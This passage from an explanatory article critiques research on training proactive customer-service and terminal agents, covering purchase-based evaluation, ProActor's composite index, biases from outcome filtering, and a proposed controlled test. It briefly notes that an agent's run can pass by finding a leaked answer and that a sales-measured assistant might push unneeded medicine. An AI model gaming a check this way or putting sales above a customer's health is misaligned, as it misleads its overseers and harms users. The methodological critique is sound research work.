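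The experiment also has no assistant trained on targets that a model wrote without seeing the later turns. So it can't show how much of the improvement comes from using the observed outcome and how much comes from separately rewarding questions and stopping.

### From the test to the pharmacy

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 100 times as much data and put it into a live service with thousands of users a day. In a four-week A/B test, some users got the new model and a control group got the previous one. The new model scored 93% for the completeness of the information it gathered and 88% for good questions, in a mix of automated and human checks. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those of a human service.

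The purchase figure compares the new model with historical data from a separate service staffed by people, not with the control group. That service may have had different customers and prices, and the data may come from a different season. The paper gives no control group results for purchases or for the two quality scores, so readers can't tell whether the new model did better than the old one.

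A purchase isn't a health outcome either. If the human service sold something to 20 of every 100 customers and the assistant sold something to 37, the additional 17 may have found the right medicine, or some may have bought one they didn't need. Sometimes the best advice is to see a doctor, which would count as a failure if success were measured by purchases. Asking customers a week later whether they felt better would be a more relevant check, but it too would need a control group because most colds improve within a week anyway.

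The published evidence doesn't establish that the deployed model is "superior to human experts", as the paper's abstract says, or comparable to them, as its conclusion says.

### ProActor's score

Ding and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the shop chats that passed their filter. At each turn the model wrote four sets of proposed actions, and GPT-4.1-mini graded them with a rubric that favoured early, correct proposals. Reinforcement learning then made the better-graded proposals more likely. The best version scored 0.729 on the researchers' composite index, compared with 0.170 for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the labels.

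The index combines three measures of how consistently proposals match the labels with three measures of timing. Each measure is rescaled so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. With $CI$ as the average of the consistency measures and $TI$ as the average of the timing measures, the index is

$$\frac{2 \times CI \times TI}{CI + TI}.$$

This harmonic mean punishes imbalance. A model with 1.0 for consistency and 0.1 for timing scores 0.18.

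| Version of the 14B model | Index | Average match with labels | Timing score | Proposals marked ready | Ready proposals without support in the labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.224 | 52% | 7.7% |
| Untrained, reasons first | 0.625 | 0.423 | 0.184 | 28% | 3.1% |
| Supervised, small add-on trained | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.210 | 53% | 9.1% |
| Supervised, whole model trained | 0.555 | 0.482 | 0.114 | 13% | 0.3% |
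| Reinforcement learning | 0.729 | 0.426 | 0.235 | 55% | 7.1% |

The comparison with 0.170 makes the gain look larger than it is. That score comes from supervised training that changed only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA, which the reinforcement-learned model also used). Supervised training of the whole model reached 0.555, and the untrained model reached 0.625 when it reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning seems to have combined the accuracy of the model with reasoning and the readiness of the model without it.

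A model also scores higher on the index by marking more proposals as ready, whether or not they are, and it gets timing credit even for a proposal made many turns before the action becomes possible. The 7.1% in the last column lowers the model's score, but it is only one of six measures and should probably have more weight for an agent that issues refunds.

The rescaling makes a model's index depend on which other models are in the comparison. A second version trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.684 in the main comparison and 0.603 in a comparison of reward designs, even though its underlying measurements were the same.

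More importantly, the index measures agreement with labels made by GPT-4.1-mini, which also graded the proposals during training. The trained agents behaved much the same in small trials with Gemini-2.5-flash or Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, so the choice of grader may not matter much, but those trials used the same labels. Ding and colleagues also define measures based on triggered actions, but they didn't calculate them for the models trained with reinforcement learning.

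The ranking was different on the mortgage calls, which had no log and so no filter. The better of the two trained versions scored 0.623, while an untrained Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.730. The missing filter is only one possible reason, since the calls were also longer and there were only 774 to train on. Ding and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered shop chats, which would have shown directly what the filter contributes.

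### What a filter removes along with the errors

A filter that compares labels with outcomes removes some wrong labels, but it also changes the mix of cases. Since one failed click usually excludes a whole shop chat, the filter tends to remove chats in which the agent had more to do. If clicks pass or fail independently, a chat with one labelled click has an 87% chance of staying in the data, and a chat with five has a 50% chance.

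It probably also favours slow agents. A label fails when the agent clicks before the oracle model marks the action as possible, which happens more often with agents who act quickly. An assistant meant to act early then learns mainly from chats in which people acted slowly.

Ding and colleagues filtered the chats before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test set is missing the same kinds of chats as the training set. Without the filter, the test set would have had about 987 chats instead of 692. Suppose an agent makes the right proposal on 80% of turns in the chats that passed the filter and 60% in the chats that failed. It would score 80% on the filtered test, but customers would get the right proposal on only 74% of turns.

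Much larger datasets show a similar shift. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced training data for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. A language model wrote about 1.03 million tasks with a test for each, then attempted them, and only 50,733 runs passed. Tasks from projects in the programming language Go yielded passing runs more than twice as often as those from Python projects, so Python fell from 34% of the tasks to 22% of the training runs, while Go rose from 22% to 37%. Some of the tasks without a passing run were hard, and others probably had faulty tests that no agent could pass.

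The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and abandoned attempts from which a model learns to diagnose a problem and recover. A run can also succeed because the agent found a leaked answer. For these reasons, the pipeline in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has a language model review how each run proceeded instead of selecting runs by their result alone.

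### Filtered, unfiltered and random training sets

Recent experiments have compared these choices, mostly for programming agents and reasoning models. They usually train on complete solutions written by a stronger model, after filtering out the ones that seem to have failed. This differs from checking a label on turn 9 of a chat, but in both cases filtering makes the data cleaner and leaves less of it.

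Models can improve after training on filtered data even if the filter didn't help. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on the runs that had passed their tests. Scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on the first version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and by about 10 points on the second. These gains are measured against the same models before training, so they measure the effect of the data as a whole, including any effect of the filter. Training on a random selection of runs, passed or failed, might have helped as much or less.

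Filtering looks less useful when researchers compare it with random selection. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes an experiment with 63,200 model-written answers for each subject, in which every filter had to keep 31,600. For mathematics, training on a random half produced a better model than training on the answers kept by any filter. Filters did better for programming and science, but none of them beat training on all the answers.

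*SERA* (2026) reports no benefit from stricter checks on programming data, even when the training sets are the same size. A model changes some code, writes a description of the change, and then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The check measures how many of the original lines reappear. This is a weak test of outcome, because a second solution could work without sharing any lines with the first.

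*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports lower scores after filtering the training data. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on all the runs for synthetic tasks, 6.7% when trained on only the completed runs, and 5.1% when trained on only the successful ones. The filters discarded more than half of the data, so the result doesn't show that successful runs are worse training examples. The benchmark also has only 89 tasks, so the largest gap is about six or seven tasks.

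A smaller training set can still produce a better system if it is filtered well. In *Meta-Task* (2026), training on 3,221 runs that had passed both their tests and an LLM judge produced a better agent than training on 5,004 runs that had only passed the tests. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares a filter based on agents' behaviour with one based on their results. The behaviour filter led to a higher overall score (30.7 against 26.1), but the results filter improved performance in slightly more of the twelve settings (eight against seven). In both papers, a passing result alone did not reliably identify the runs worth imitating.

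Some of the disagreement probably comes from the quality of the checks. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) finds that tests written by a model and tests written by experts agree on the same programs at a kappa of only 0.07, compared with 0.77 between junior and senior experts. Filtering with such model-written tests would discard programs almost regardless of the experts' verdicts. The paper still concludes that training data needs some form of verification.

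A student model mainly learns the systematic errors in its training labels, so a filter should help most when it removes those. Removing the same number of random errors might improve the model little and discard a lot of data.

A filter that scores all examples on one scale can also remove a whole category. In *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025), a model predicts whether a gene becomes more active, less active or neither. Keeping the examples the labelling model was most certain about overall reduced the score for "neither" to 0.12. Keeping the most certain examples within each category raised it to 0.31. This filter used the model's own certainty rather than outcomes, but a shop could use the same fix by filtering refunds, exchanges and look-ups separately.

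Verifying difficult cases is worth the effort. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) trains models to search for information and answer questions, and its ablation tests difficulty and verification separately. Training on verified questions based on easy examples, or on unverified questions based on hard ones, worked less well than the full method, which used hard, verified questions alongside the original data.

Results need more caution when LLM judges both select the training data and score the trained model. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), a model trained on 4,000 examples chosen by GPT-4o-mini did about as well as one trained on the full dataset, and better than models trained on random subsets. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, is also scored by a language model, so the selected examples may lead to higher scores from such judges without being more useful to people.

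### A test that would settle it

A developer could test this directly with the shop chats. The developer would first set aside 2,000 of the 10,042 chats at random, before any filtering. About 5,600 of the remaining 8,042 would pass the log check, and that number would determine the size of the other sets.

| Training set | Chats | What comparing it with the checked set would show |
|---|---:|---|
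| Passed the log check | 5,600 | – |
| Random | 5,600 | Whether the check improves the data at all |
| Random, with the same mix of actions and chat lengths as the checked set | 5,600 | Whether the benefit comes from better labels or from easier chats |
| Chosen by an LLM judge | 5,600 | Whether the log adds anything to a model's opinion |
| All remaining chats | 8,042 | Whether the check is worth the data it discards |

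The last row matters because a developer doesn't have to choose between sets of equal size. A larger set with more mistakes could produce a better system even if each checked label is more useful. Sets with the same number of chats should also have about the same number of labelled turns, since 5,600 long chats would provide more training data than 5,600 short ones.

All the agents would then be tested on the same new outcomes. The 2,000 unfiltered chats are a start, but clicks alone are not enough to score the agents, because the checked set contains only chats in which the labels already agreed with clicks. An agent trained on that set may score higher only because it is better at predicting what human agents do. Annotators reading turn by turn could record when each action first became possible, which would also show which proposals came too early. The strongest test would assign new customers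 to the agents at random and measure whether their problems were solved and whether they had to contact the shop again.

The developer would have to train each agent several times, because the result of a single run depends partly on chance. In one of the comparisons in *SERA*, repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. With three runs per training set, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

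$$1.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

so a gap of 2 points could easily be luck. With ten runs the standard error falls to about 0.6, and the same gap would be fairly convincing.
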